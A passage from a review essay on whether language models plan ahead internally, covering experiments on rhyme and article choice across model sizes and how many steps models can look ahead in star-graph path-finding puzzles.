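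Evidence from Haiku counts against the further objection that "rabbit" is just the topic of the poem. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model used "habit" instead, which has the right sound but no connection with carrots. Their graph also shows that the sound of the first line activates both words. Haiku therefore represents a word in advance because it rhymes, and uses it to choose the words before it. This is a minimal plan, but it is enough to count as look-ahead. The Sonnet 4.5 example is less clear, because "fight" and "light" each fit both the subject of the poem and the rhyme.

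### Several candidates, but no sign of evaluation

Haiku represents both "rabbit" and "habit", and the base version of Gemma represents two possible tokens for its formula. Representing two candidates isn't search if the model just uses the stronger one. Removing that candidate would then lead to the next one being used, as happened with "habit", without the model comparing two possible lines.

Haiku might not be treating "rabbit" and "habit" as alternatives. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model lists of words and used the lens to see which words it represented. After it had read only "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When all 80 words in a list belonged to one category, nearly all of them appeared after the model had read only the first few. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those it had read appeared at a time. The researchers concluded that the model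 represents a category through its members. "Rabbit" and "habit" could likewise be how Haiku represents "words that rhyme with 'grab it'". This is only a suggestion, because the experiment used a different method and did not test rhyme.

In another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, a model did choose between two strategies before answering. According to the prompt, the model had last chosen A, the outcome had made it happy or sad, and it should consider whether to repeat its choice or switch. The prompt named both strategies, but the lens strongly showed only the one that suited the outcome. Swapping the two strategies in the activations reversed the model's answer. Still, the model could make this choice from the previous outcome alone, without predicting what A or B would lead to next.

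As with Leela's moves, to show that the model compares rhymes, researchers would have to find its estimate of how well each rhyme would work and show that altering this estimate changes the model's choice. The model might use attention to compare rhymes, and attribution graphs could easily miss this because they treat attention patterns as fixed. The lack of evidence for search in these experiments is therefore only weak evidence that models don't search.

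## Does implicit planning increase with model size?

Comparing models within one family tests the effect of size better than comparing Claude 3.5 Haiku with Gemma-2-2B. Hanna and Ameisen did this with Qwen-3, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. They traced the internal computation of models of five sizes (0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters) and tested only the behaviour of a sixth, with 32 billion.

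### Three tests of agreement

In each test, the model chooses a short word that has to agree with a word it hasn't written yet.

| Test | Text given to the model | Next word | Later word that determines it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant | 458 |
| is/are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 | 360 |
| el/la | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es ("The sea animal with eight tentacles is") | el | pulpo (octopus) | 411 |

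In the first test, "a" is correct in 353 of the 458 examples, so a model that always predicted "a" would be 77% accurate. Hanna and Ameisen therefore report recall for each word separately. Recall for "an" is the share of examples requiring "an" in which the model predicts it.

The two smallest models wrote "a" every time, so their recall for "an" was zero. Recall rose steadily through 4 and 8 billion parameters and passed 0.8 at 14 billion. On the second test, the two smallest models failed when the answer was "is", the 4-billion model scored just below chance, and models from 8 billion upwards made no mistakes. The models did worse in Spanish, where recall for "la" improved with size but never exceeded 0.6, perhaps because Qwen-3 is weaker in languages other than English and Chinese.

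To check whether the small models failed because they couldn't produce the answer, Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article or verb and let the models continue. Even the smallest models then usually produced the right noun, and every model gave the right number of animals. The small models gave the right number even after the wrong verb, in phrases like "there are 1 dog". They could subtract 4 from 5, but the result didn't influence their choice of verb.

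After a wrong verb, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models instead often changed the number to fit, for example by answering "1" after "is" when more than one animal was left. Some of the improvement with size may therefore come from a greater general sensitivity to grammatical agreement, which affects both the choice of verb before a number and the choice of number after a verb.

### From "accountant" to "an"

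To find out how the models choose the article, Hanna and Ameisen used the same kind of attribution graph that revealed Haiku's rhymes. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the job description activates features for "accountant", which in turn activate features that raise the probability of "an". The researchers then searched for such planning features automatically. A feature qualified if it was active on the last word of the prompt and either directly promoted the planned noun or had that noun in at least half of the ten texts that activated it most.

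They set these planning features to zero when a model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five when it had chosen the wrong one. Removing the features lowered the probability of the correct article, and boosting them raised it sharply. Both effects appeared almost entirely in examples that required "an". When "a" is correct, a model's general preference for "a" is enough, so planning adds little. Removing the same number of random features occasionally did some harm, but boosting random features never helped.

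The researchers also tested whether the "accountant" feature pushes the output directly towards "an", just as one word can suggest another that often appears next to it. They repeated the interventions while holding all the other features fixed, so that only this direct push could operate. The effects were much weaker, and boosting the planning features now lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. Most of the influence must therefore pass through later features, such as those that promote "an". In another check, the researchers boosted the planning features while the models continued ordinary stories. The models often wrote the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it.

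One could still object that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word, so choosing "an" is just starting to write it. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this explanation is much less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where they found the same kind of mechanism. In the Spanish test, they found few planning features, and interventions had little effect.

They also tested Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle". In a test of only ten sentences, replacing one sentence's planning features with another's produced the expected measure word in about 20% of cases at the small end of the model range and 52% at the large end. The direct push alone was about half as effective as the full intervention, possibly because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns.

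The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models seem to have a working planning mechanism that they use inconsistently. They had many active planning features when they correctly wrote "an" and far fewer when they failed. The two smallest models rarely had any, while the 14-billion-parameter model had many even when it failed. Boosting the features corrected many of the mid-sized models' errors, so the later steps from the noun to the article must already be in place. These models fail at least partly because they don't reliably activate the planning features in the first place. This partial ability makes the improvement with size look gradual, even though the smallest models score zero.

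### Rhyming without preparing the line

Choosing an article requires looking only one word ahead. To test planning over a longer span, Hanna and Ameisen used 985 first lines of couplets, which the 32-billion-parameter model had written on 43 topics. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with a proper rhyme, or 80% if words that share only a vowel, such as "craze" and "page", also count.

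The mechanism differed from the one in Haiku. Given "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It showed little sign of a planned rhyme when it began the second line. Partway through, features that mark the approaching end of a line became active. These directed attention back to the end of the first line, which brought the sound of "stayed" forward and eventually led to "laid". When the researchers boosted these features, most of the models rhymed more than two words early.

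Hanna and Ameisen then tried to change the rhyme in advance. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for its rhyme by −3 and added the features for a different rhyme at seven times their usual strength. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning. It is a weak form, because features at the end of the first line may only record the sound that the model has to match later.

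A harder test checked whether the rest of the line had adapted to the new rhyme. The researchers removed the last word from the original second line and from the steered one, then asked the model to supply it while still steering towards the new rhyme. The new rhyme was equally likely after either version. In the two larger models, steering had changed the earlier words in the line more than random variation would, but not in a way that led up to the new rhyme. The results for these two models slightly favoured backward planning, but not enough to establish it.

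### Short phrases in stories

In a few of the 14-billion-parameter model's couplets, features for a specific word were active a little earlier. One promoted "night" before the model had written "in the". To test whether such features can shape a phrase, the researchers boosted them in each model while it continued fragments of simple children's stories.

One story originally continued "She saw a cat and started to follow it". With the "night" feature boosted, it became "She saw a cat in the night". Boosting a feature for "dream" produced "had a recurring dream". Larger models were more likely to use the boosted word, and when an output was coherent and contained the word, they were more likely to have changed the preceding words to fit it. But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only 10% of outputs contained the word, remained coherent and changed the preceding words to fit.

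This is evidence that larger models can prepare a short phrase for a word an experimenter has inserted. It is weaker evidence that they do so on their own, because these features appeared in only a small minority of couplets. The adapted text was also usually a stock phrase, such as "in the night", which a model might learn as a unit.

Across these experiments, forward planning improves at smaller model sizes than backward planning does. Models can end a line on a planned rhyme before they are large enough to write a line that leads up to that rhyme.

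### Planning from a billion parameters?

Maar and colleagues place the start of planning at a much smaller model size. They steered 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They report evidence of planning in all of them, although it was weaker in the smaller ones.

In one example, Gemma2 9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The words before the rhyme changed to suit it, an effect Hanna and Ameisen did not find in Qwen-3.

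Both groups require forward and backward planning, so different definitions don't explain the disagreement. Maar and colleagues accept a representation of a whole rhyme family, such as words ending in "-ight", but Hanna and Ameisen also worked with rhyme sounds in their couplets.

The method of testing the words in between probably matters more. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. Given only "And stood for years, enduring every", a model that writes "trick" must be relying on the line itself, since the line containing "brick" is gone. Every model supplied a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance. Steered lines led to their new rhymes about as often as unsteered lines led to the original ones.

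In the Qwen-3 test, by contrast, steering stayed on while the model chose the last word. This strongly favoured the new rhyme regardless of the earlier words in the line, and could have hidden any contribution from them. The deletion test is more sensitive, but a model can pass it by planning only a word or two ahead. For example, "golden" makes "light" more likely even if the model chose the rhyme immediately before writing "golden".

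The choice of models also matters. Among the instruction-tuned models that Maar and colleagues tested, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 rhymed slightly better than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. A study of couplets that uses only Qwen models will therefore probably find planning at larger sizes than a study that includes Gemma.

Both groups also tested "a" and "an", and their results seem to conflict. Maar and colleagues used pairs of nouns such as "eye" and "heart", and found that steering a model towards a noun that begins with a consonant made it write "an" less often. This worked in all 23 models, whereas the two smallest Qwen-3 models never wrote "an" in Hanna and Ameisen's study. But the tasks were not equally hard. Maar and colleagues showed the models two worked examples, one with "a bicycle" and one with "an airplane", and kept only questions that at least two of three fairly small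 models could answer. Hanna and Ameisen gave one randomly chosen example, which usually contained "a".

The two studies also measure different things. One measures whether a model chooses the right article unaided, and the other measures whether steering can change its choice. The steering may contain more than the noun, because it is the average difference in everything the model represents after two sets of questions. If a model has already begun to prepare the article by the end of the question, steering can change the article directly rather than through the noun. Maar and colleagues did not run an equivalent of the test that blocked direct effects.

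They do have a partial answer from a small experiment on Gemma3 27B. They asked the model how many keys were left after some were lost, and steered answers of "3" towards "1". The steering changed the number in 9% of cases. Replacing "are" with "is" without steering never changed it, so in those 9% of cases the steering must have changed the planned number and not just the verb.

Both studies find that planning increases with model size, but they differ on the size at which it starts, mostly because they use different tasks and methods. Small models can carry information about a rhyme or an answer, and experimenters can use it to change the models' output. But only larger models seem to use that information reliably without help, at least in the Qwen family.

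A further experiment suggests that larger models also represent more specific information in advance. "Night" and "light" rhyme, so steering a model from one to the other requires a representation of the word, not just the rhyming sound. Maar and colleagues could change the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B, but by up to 50 in Gemma3 27B. They reported this for only one first line.

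### Information that most models don't use

Ma and Rui tested larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters, to see whether readable information about the rhyme at the line break increases with model size, and whether larger models also use that information more.

In all three model families studied, the information about the rhyme that a probe could read at the line break grew with model size. The measure was how much better the probe predicted the rhyme from the line break than from the first word of the new line. In Gemma-3, this advantage rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it was clear only in the largest model of each family.

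They tested whether the models use this information by taking pairs of prompts whose first lines differed only in the last word, such as "silent doom" and "silent dread". They copied activations from one prompt into the other at a single position, across all layers. The table shows how often the model then switched to the other prompt's rhyme.

| Model | Parameters | Activations copied at the rhyme word | Activations copied at the line break |
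|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 1% | 7% |
| | 1.7 billion | 15% | 2% |
| | 4 billion | 42% | 7% |
| | 8 billion | 53% | 2% |
| | 14 billion | 63% | 7% |
| | 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 | 1 billion | 37% | 1% |
| | 4 billion | 78% | 0% |
| | 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| | 27 billion | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 | 1 billion | 59% | 2% |
| | 3 billion | 87% | 0% |
| | 8 billion | 79% | 0% |
| | 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

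The figures for the rhyme word rise steadily with model size in Qwen3. But they mainly measure how reliably a model rhymes, because copying activations at that word is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt.

The line break is more informative because it has no sound of its own. Only Gemma-3-27B depends on it, and Ma and Rui traced the effect to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which copy information from the rhyme word to the line break. Changing what these heads copied switched the rhyme in 57% of lines, compared with 63% for replacing everything at the line break in the most effective single layer.

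Size alone can't explain this pattern. The 70-billion-parameter Llama, the 32-billion Qwen3 and the 12-billion Gemma-3 don't use the line break, yet Maar and colleagues could steer the smaller Gemma2 9B from that position. Something about how Google designed or trained certain Gemma models seems to matter, but Ma and Rui don't identify what it is.

The zeros in the table don't prove that the other models never plan. A model can attend to the rhyme word whenever it needs to, without storing a copy at the line break. Even Gemma3 27B still planned well when Maar and colleagues stopped it from attending to just the rhyme word or just the line break, and it failed only when they blocked both. Ma and Rui also used only five pairs of prompts and supplied the first few words of the second line, which left less to plan. They counted only the final rhyme, so their test didn't measure whether the words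 before it adapted.

For very small models, there is more direct evidence against a plan at the line break. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one experiment, Jacopin boosted a feature for a chosen word at the line break before Gemma 2 2B wrote the last line of a short poem. In 703 of 720 lines, the chosen word became the first word of the line, but the rhyme stayed the same. One line read "Around the beach he soon found out", where "around" was the chosen word and "out" fitted the poem's existing rhyme. The intervention was strong enough to change the text, but its effect didn't last until the end of the line.

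Since this result could depend on the choice of feature, Jacopin also replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. He sees this as limiting where the Haiku result applies, not refuting it.

### What else changes with size

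Bigger models usually differ from smaller ones in more than their number of parameters. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of post-training for the flagship models, but the smaller models were trained largely by distillation from larger ones. The 32-billion-parameter model is a flagship and the five smaller ones are not, so adding it to the comparison changes the training method as well as the size.

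The base models, which had none of this later training, were slightly better than the tuned versions at choosing "an" from 1.7 billion parameters upwards, so later training can't be responsible for that ability. When the choice was between "is" and "are", though, only the tuned models reached high recall for "is". A 14-billion-parameter base model could work out that one dog was left and still choose the wrong verb, so more parameters were not enough for this task. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the tuned models did better because their later training included a large amount of mathematics.

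Models of similar size can also differ in how they use information about the future. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters while they wrote stories. In all four, probes could predict what kind of event was coming, such as a change in a relationship, for at least the next four events, but they did clearly better than predictions from the text alone only for the next event. The researchers then tried to control how many social events a story contained by steering the model along a probe's direction. This worked in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, but not in Gemma, where the probes had been most accurate. The Gemma test was a small pilot, and steering every token can change a story without changing a plan. Still, it is another case in which how well probes can read information doesn't match how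 much that information influences the output.

The quality of the tools may also vary with model size. Researchers train a separate set of features for each model, and if the features are worse for small models, those models will appear to plan less. Jacopin found that the strength of his interventions varied by more than six orders of magnitude and depended far more on the features he used than on the model he tested. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 responded more strongly than the 1.7-billion-parameter one, although the probabilities were only a few in a million. The behavioural results from Qwen3 avoid this problem because counting how often a model writes "an" requires no features.

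Jacopin also criticises how Maar and colleagues compared models. They multiplied every steering vector by 1.5, but the vectors were about 30 times as long in Gemma 2 2B as in the 1-billion-parameter Llama, so the size of the intervention differed greatly between models. The criticism has some merit, but activations are also much larger in some models than in others, so a longer vector isn't necessarily a larger change relative to a model's usual activations.

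A sharp threshold can also be an artefact of how researchers score a test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that abilities often seem to appear suddenly because the score is all-or-nothing, while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. The choice between articles shows how this could happen. As a simplification, suppose that

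ln(p_an / p_a) = e − b,

where b is the model's general preference for "a" and e is the evidence for "an" that it gets from representing the noun. Let b be 2, an invented figure. If e is 1.5, "an" gets 38% of the probability the two articles share, and the model writes "a". If e is 2.5, "an" gets 62%, and the model writes "an". A modest increase in evidence could therefore take recall from zero to one if all the examples were alike.

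*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) disputes the general argument. On two large sets of exam questions, it still found a tipping point when measuring probabilities, which came when the training loss fell below a certain level. Even if planning has such a tipping point, it may not correspond to a fixed number of parameters, since training on more data can also lower the loss. For Qwen-3, the partial mechanisms at 4 and 8 billion parameters suggest that planning improves gradually. This family becomes reliable on the article test at 14 billion parameters, but that should not be taken as the size at which language models begin to plan.

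The trend is also hard to extend to the strongest models. Tests of planning features across model sizes stop at 14 billion parameters, and the copying tests stop at 70 billion. The clearest example of a planned rhyme comes from Haiku, but Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's size, so it can't be placed on a graph of planning against size. Jacopin describes Haiku as roughly 100 to 1,000 times larger than the models he tested, but this can only be an estimate. Larger models also tend to have more layers, and so more steps of computation in each pass.

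Despite these problems, I would still expect larger models to plan more, if other things are equal.

The increase appears within a single model family, in both base and tuned models, and in tests that use different methods. Wu and colleagues found that larger models gain more from preparing for later tokens, which also suggests that planning increases with size, although preparation isn't always planning. The evidence doesn't support a rule that any model above a certain size will plan, or that a larger model from one family will plan more than a smaller one from another.

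### Why planning might come late and in pieces

Hanna and Ameisen think planning develops late because it is hard to learn. A model has to learn both to represent the later word early enough and to adjust the text before it to fit. The second skill differs from task to task, so learning to write "an" before "accountant" doesn't help a model build a line of verse around "night". A model with limited capacity may therefore first learn simpler ways of improving its predictions.

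This would also explain why the abilities appear separately. Articles occur in almost every English text, so choosing them well often improves a model's predictions. Couplets are rare, and a model can already do fairly well on them by looking back for the rhyme when it nears the end of the line. The Qwen-3 models seem to use different mechanisms for the two tasks. Maar and colleagues likewise found that the attention heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma2 9B contribute little to answering questions. If planning is a collection of separate skills, a model's score on one task is a poor predictor of whether it plans on another.

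Ordinary training may also do little to encourage planning. Hanna and Ameisen cite an argument by Bachmann and Nagarajan about teacher forcing, which gives a model the correct earlier words at every step of training. Suppose the training text contains "an accountant" and the model predicts "a". Training penalizes that one error, but the text then supplies "an", and the model can easily predict "accountant". When the model writes on its own, it has to continue from its own "a", and must either make a grammatical error or choose a different noun.

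In reinforcement learning, a model typically generates its own text and receives a reward for the result, so an early mistake can spoil the rest. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that such training may put more pressure on models to plan. The Sokoban agents show that rewards can produce planning in a small network, but the evidence from language models is indirect. Maar and colleagues found higher planning scores in instruction-tuned models than in base models, while in the Qwen-3 comparison the tuned models did better on verbs and the base models did better on articles. Neither comparison separates reinforcement learning from the other kinds of training that tuned models receive.

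## How many steps ahead can a language model plan in one pass?

Path-finding puzzles let researchers measure how many steps ahead a model plans, because the experimenter chooses how many steps separate the start from the goal. Experiments on rhymes and articles can show that a model represents a later word in advance, but they don't measure how many steps it plans.

### A puzzle with one hard step

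In a star graph, several branches of equal length run outwards from a central node. This one has three branches of three nodes:

```
      2 --- 9 --- 4
     /
    7 --- 5 --- 1 --- 8  (target)
     \
      3 --- 6 --- 0
```

The model has to find a path from 7 to 8. Instead of the drawing, it receives a shuffled list of connections (6 0, 1 8, 7 2, 3 6, 7 5, 9 4, 5 1, 2 9, 7 3), followed by the start and the target.

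Only the first step is difficult, because nothing at the start, node 7, distinguishes the branches through 2, 5 and 3. The model can choose between them by working backwards from the target, node 8. The list connects 8 to 1, 1 to 5, and 5 to 7, so the first step is to 5. The model could instead follow all three branches forwards until one reached 8, but that takes more work. After 5, there is only one way to go.

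Behaviour alone is unusually good evidence of look-ahead in these puzzles. Each one has new random labels, so a model can't rely on memorised answers, and a guess is right one time in three. A model that reliably answers "5" straight away must therefore have worked through the later nodes internally.

### Why ordinary training can miss the first step

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) found that ordinary training can fail to teach even this. They trained models to write the whole path (7, 5, 1, 8) using the usual training method, teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens at every position.

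Those tokens reveal most of the answer. To predict 1, the model only has to look up which node comes after 5. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer. The cheat fails on the first step, because three nodes come after 7. But once a model has learned the cheat, it learns nothing more about the path from predicting the later nodes, so it has to learn the first step from that step alone.

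Researchers trained a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which is not a transformer, on 200,000 graphs of one shape at a time. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the right path about as often as guessing would. When given a random first step, they nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not it was the right path, except on some graphs with many branches.

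Training on the reversed path solved the problem, since each node on the way back from the target has only one predecessor. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried replacing the correct earlier tokens with meaningless placeholders, which makes the cheat impossible. In most cases, the models then couldn't learn even the training graphs. With some easier kinds of graph, though, they learned to solve new examples, and GPT-2 Large learned the nodes nearest the target first.

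The star graph models fail on the first choice, which is a different problem from the familiar one of small errors accumulating. A model that gets each token right 99% of the time will write a 200-token answer without a mistake only about 13% of the time, but it may still have learned a good plan.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also offer a theoretical reason why the first step is so hard to learn by itself. Suppose the answer requires a chain of l small operations, such as "find the node before this one", and the model has C candidates for each. If one wrong operation ruins the answer, partly correct chains earn no credit, so training has to find the correct chain among C^l possibilities. If C were 10, for example, there would be 1,000 possible chains of three operations and 100,000 of five. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions, but it suggests that each extra operation multiplies the difficulty.

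Later work supports the view that the training objective causes the failure. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy on graphs with two branches, even with more data or a larger model, while training on several future tokens succeeded. On binary trees, where the path forks again at each node and the cheat no longer works, next-token training began to succeed and improved with scale. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports close to 100% on every star graph tested after training models to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token, so transformers can represent a solution. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also attributes the failure to the training objective.

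### A mix of easy and hard graphs

Small transformers can learn to look much further ahead if their training covers easy and hard cases evenly, as Saparov, Pawar and colleagues found in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024). Their models had to name only the next node, so there was no later path to cheat on. Most of the graphs were less regular than stars, and the researchers measured their difficulty by

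L = min( |P|, max_i |S_i| ),

where P is the path to the target and the S_i are the other paths from the start. The formula takes the smaller number because a model can stop searching when it either reaches the target or runs out of wrong paths.

In randomly generated graphs, L is usually only 1 or 2. A six-layer model trained on such graphs did badly when L was 5, although its training had included some graphs with that value. The same kind of model was nearly perfect when every value of L from 1 to 20 was equally common in training. When trained only on graphs with L up to 12, it could also solve those with L of 13 or 14, but none beyond that. Rewriting the graphs as sentences, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", made little difference to how the models learned.

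To find out how the successful models work, Saparov and colleagues changed attention weights one at a time and traced the ones that affected the answer. They found a procedure they call path merging. For each node, the network stores a set of nodes reachable from it. If the set for node 1 contains 3, and the set for 3 contains 5, a layer can merge the two sets to record that 1 leads to 5. The network does this for all nodes at once. Path merging explained nearly all the test cases they analysed in the successful models, and they did not find it in an untrained network.

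A network that merges paths forwards works out where several branches lead and then chooses the one that reaches the target. This is closer to search than anything researchers have found in Claude 3.5 Haiku's rhymes. However, the network may also merge paths backwards from the target, and in a star graph there is only one line to follow in that direction.

Saparov and colleagues trained an eight-layer model 14 times on each graph size, and the share of successful runs fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. They then limited the graphs to 31 nodes and enlarged the model. Larger models reached a partial solution sooner, but model size had no clear relation to the amount of training needed to reach the full solution. They concluded that scale alone is unlikely to produce robust search. However, all their networks were tiny compared with language models, and they accept that much larger ones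 might behave differently.

A model with three layers could learn to write out a search step by step, following one branch and backing up at dead ends, but this also became harder to learn on larger graphs. Bigger models needed fewer examples but more computation overall.

### How far can a fixed number of layers reach?

Even with ideal training, the number of layers limits how far a model can look ahead in one pass. The limit depends on what each layer does.

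Suppose a path runs through nine nodes, A to I, joined by eight connections. A network that follows one connection per layer needs eight layers to get from I back to A, but one that merges paths needs only three. The first layer joins neighbouring connections into A–C, C–E, E–G and G–I, the second joins those into A–E and E–I, and the third joins those into A–I.

*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) gives an example of the slower method. Its network runs the same layers repeatedly, and on each run information can move only between connected nodes. Accuracy on questions that require N steps jumps from chance to nearly perfect once the network gets N runs. The network needs N runs because of the restriction on how information moves, which ordinary transformers don't have.

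Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, designed transformers that use the faster method to guide a written-out search. With k layers, where k is at least 3, their look-ahead at each step is

1 + 2^(k−3).

In a simplified transformer, L layers can handle paths of up to 3^L connections and no more, according to *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025). Researchers have also supplied computer-checked proofs and proved that a two-layer transformer can learn a basic written-out search from suitable training data, but for deeper networks they have shown only that the right parameters exist.

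| Layers | One connection per layer | Ma and Sojoudi's design | Reach doubles with each layer | Limit for the simplified transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 27 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 32 | 243 |
| 8 | 8 | 33 | 256 | 6,561 |

For standard transformers, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that d layers are enough to tell whether two nodes are connected in any graph with up to 2^((d−20)/2) nodes, or 1,024 nodes for 40 layers. Training can also find the faster method. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), researchers trained models with two to six layers to follow chains of references through a sequence. Each added layer roughly doubled the length of the chains they could learn to follow.

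The faster method may be harder for language models to use on a star graph. In most of Saparov and colleagues' models, every position could read every other position, but in a language model each position can read only what comes before it. This means a connection early in a shuffled list can't be merged with a later one at the earlier one's position. Since the target comes after the list, the model has to trace back from it at the end of the prompt, probably at about one connection per layer. Even so, a model with dozens of layers should have enough for dozens of steps.

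### The depth ceiling

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested how many steps models can learn to plan when their training includes no easier cases. They trained each model on star graphs of a single depth (the number of nodes on each branch) and asked only for the first node. The example above has a depth of three. They left out depth two because at that depth the answer is just the node next to the target.

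Guessing succeeds more often when there are fewer branches. For k branches, they therefore converted accuracy into a skill score,

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect. They tested graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. A model passed a depth if at least one of its five scores was so high that guessing would produce it less than once in 100,000 tries.

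| Model | Training graphs per setting | Greatest depth learned |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained from scratch, 1.6 million parameters | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, size unpublished) | 100 | 5 |

The small transformer learned in two stages. It first learned to name any neighbour of the start, which amounts to guessing among the branches. Then its accuracy on new graphs either jumped to nearly 100% or stayed at chance while the model memorised its training graphs. The larger models followed a similar pattern. One would expect a sudden jump if training does not reward partly correct procedures.

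The small transformer's result is compatible with the complete failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan reported. They measured first-step accuracy on graphs with four nodes on each branch, and Xu and colleagues' small transformer also failed at that depth. It had eight layers, enough to trace back four connections one at a time. Increasing this to 16 or 32 layers didn't help, and neither did more attention heads or wider layers. The number of layers was therefore not what stopped it, although the researchers kept the other training settings fixed, and those may not suit a 32-layer network.

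Breadth is a separate difficulty. With ten branches, the small transformer couldn't learn to name a neighbour of the start node. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters solved graphs with ten branches at depth three, but failed at depth four with any number of branches. GPT-4o solved graphs with ten branches of three nodes but failed on graphs with two branches of six, which have fewer than half as many nodes.

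### How much does scale help?

Xu and colleagues stress that scale adds little, since going from a 1.6-million-parameter model to GPT-4o gained only two steps. Their data can also support a more favourable reading. Within each Qwen generation, the 32-billion-parameter model learned one more step than its smaller relative, with a fifth as many training graphs. GPT-4o reached five steps with only 100 graphs. If each step multiplies the difficulty, gaining one or two steps is a larger improvement than it sounds.

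The results at the ceiling are also erratic. At depth five, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 solved graphs with four and five branches but failed with two, three and ten, while GPT-4o failed only with four. A limit on what the models can compute wouldn't explain either pattern, so success may depend partly on luck during training, and repeated attempts might reach greater depths. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might also raise the ceiling, but they doubt it, because the models fail so abruptly and more data didn't overcome the limits of the open models.

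The researchers couldn't train OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4, so they tested it by prompting alone, with its hidden reasoning switched off. The table gives average skill across the five branch counts. In the rows with examples, each prompt included three solved graphs of the same shape.

| Model and prompt | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
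| GPT-4o, three examples | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4, no examples | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4, three examples | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

With examples, GPT-5.4 passed the test at depth seven and failed at eight. Without them, its official limit is five, but that figure depends on a strict test applied to only 100 graphs at a time. At depth six without examples, its scores correspond to about 207 correct answers out of 500, compared with about 138 from guessing, so it evidently solves some six-step graphs.

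With prompting, accuracy therefore declines gradually with depth, rather than dropping suddenly as it does with training. At depth five, GPT-4o barely beats guessing even with examples, while GPT-5.4 gets most answers right. Size may not explain this difference, since the two models also differ in their training.

### Finding a strategy and carrying it out

Models can apply a planning strategy to longer problems than the ones they can learn it from. When Xu and colleagues trained models on six-, seven- or eight-step graphs, the models never did better than guessing. But models trained on five-step graphs did better than guessing on graphs of up to eight steps, although their accuracy fell with each extra step.

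The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 learned to solve three-step graphs, and in a later analysis, 95% of its errors were nodes on the correct branch but in the wrong position. It had apparently traced the path back from the target and stopped too soon. The small transformer's attention patterns suggest the same strategy. When it had learned to solve graphs with four or five branches, its early layers attended to the target and its later layers to nodes progressively closer to the start. When training had failed, its attention showed no such order.

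The models did far better when they could write the intermediate steps. After only about 20 updates of training on answers that listed the nodes from the target back to the first step, all the Qwen models were nearly perfect at depth 20. Each token in such an answer requires a single look-up. This doesn't conflict with the trouble Saparov and colleagues had with written-out search, because their graphs contained dead ends, whereas a star graph has only one route back from the target.

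Xu and colleagues then trained the small transformer to write the full route and gradually removed the written steps, until it had to name the first node immediately. On graphs with two branches, it could then plan six steps in a single pass, twice as many as it had learned to plan without this training, so ordinary training had not reached the network's limit there. With more branches, it still couldn't plan more than three steps.

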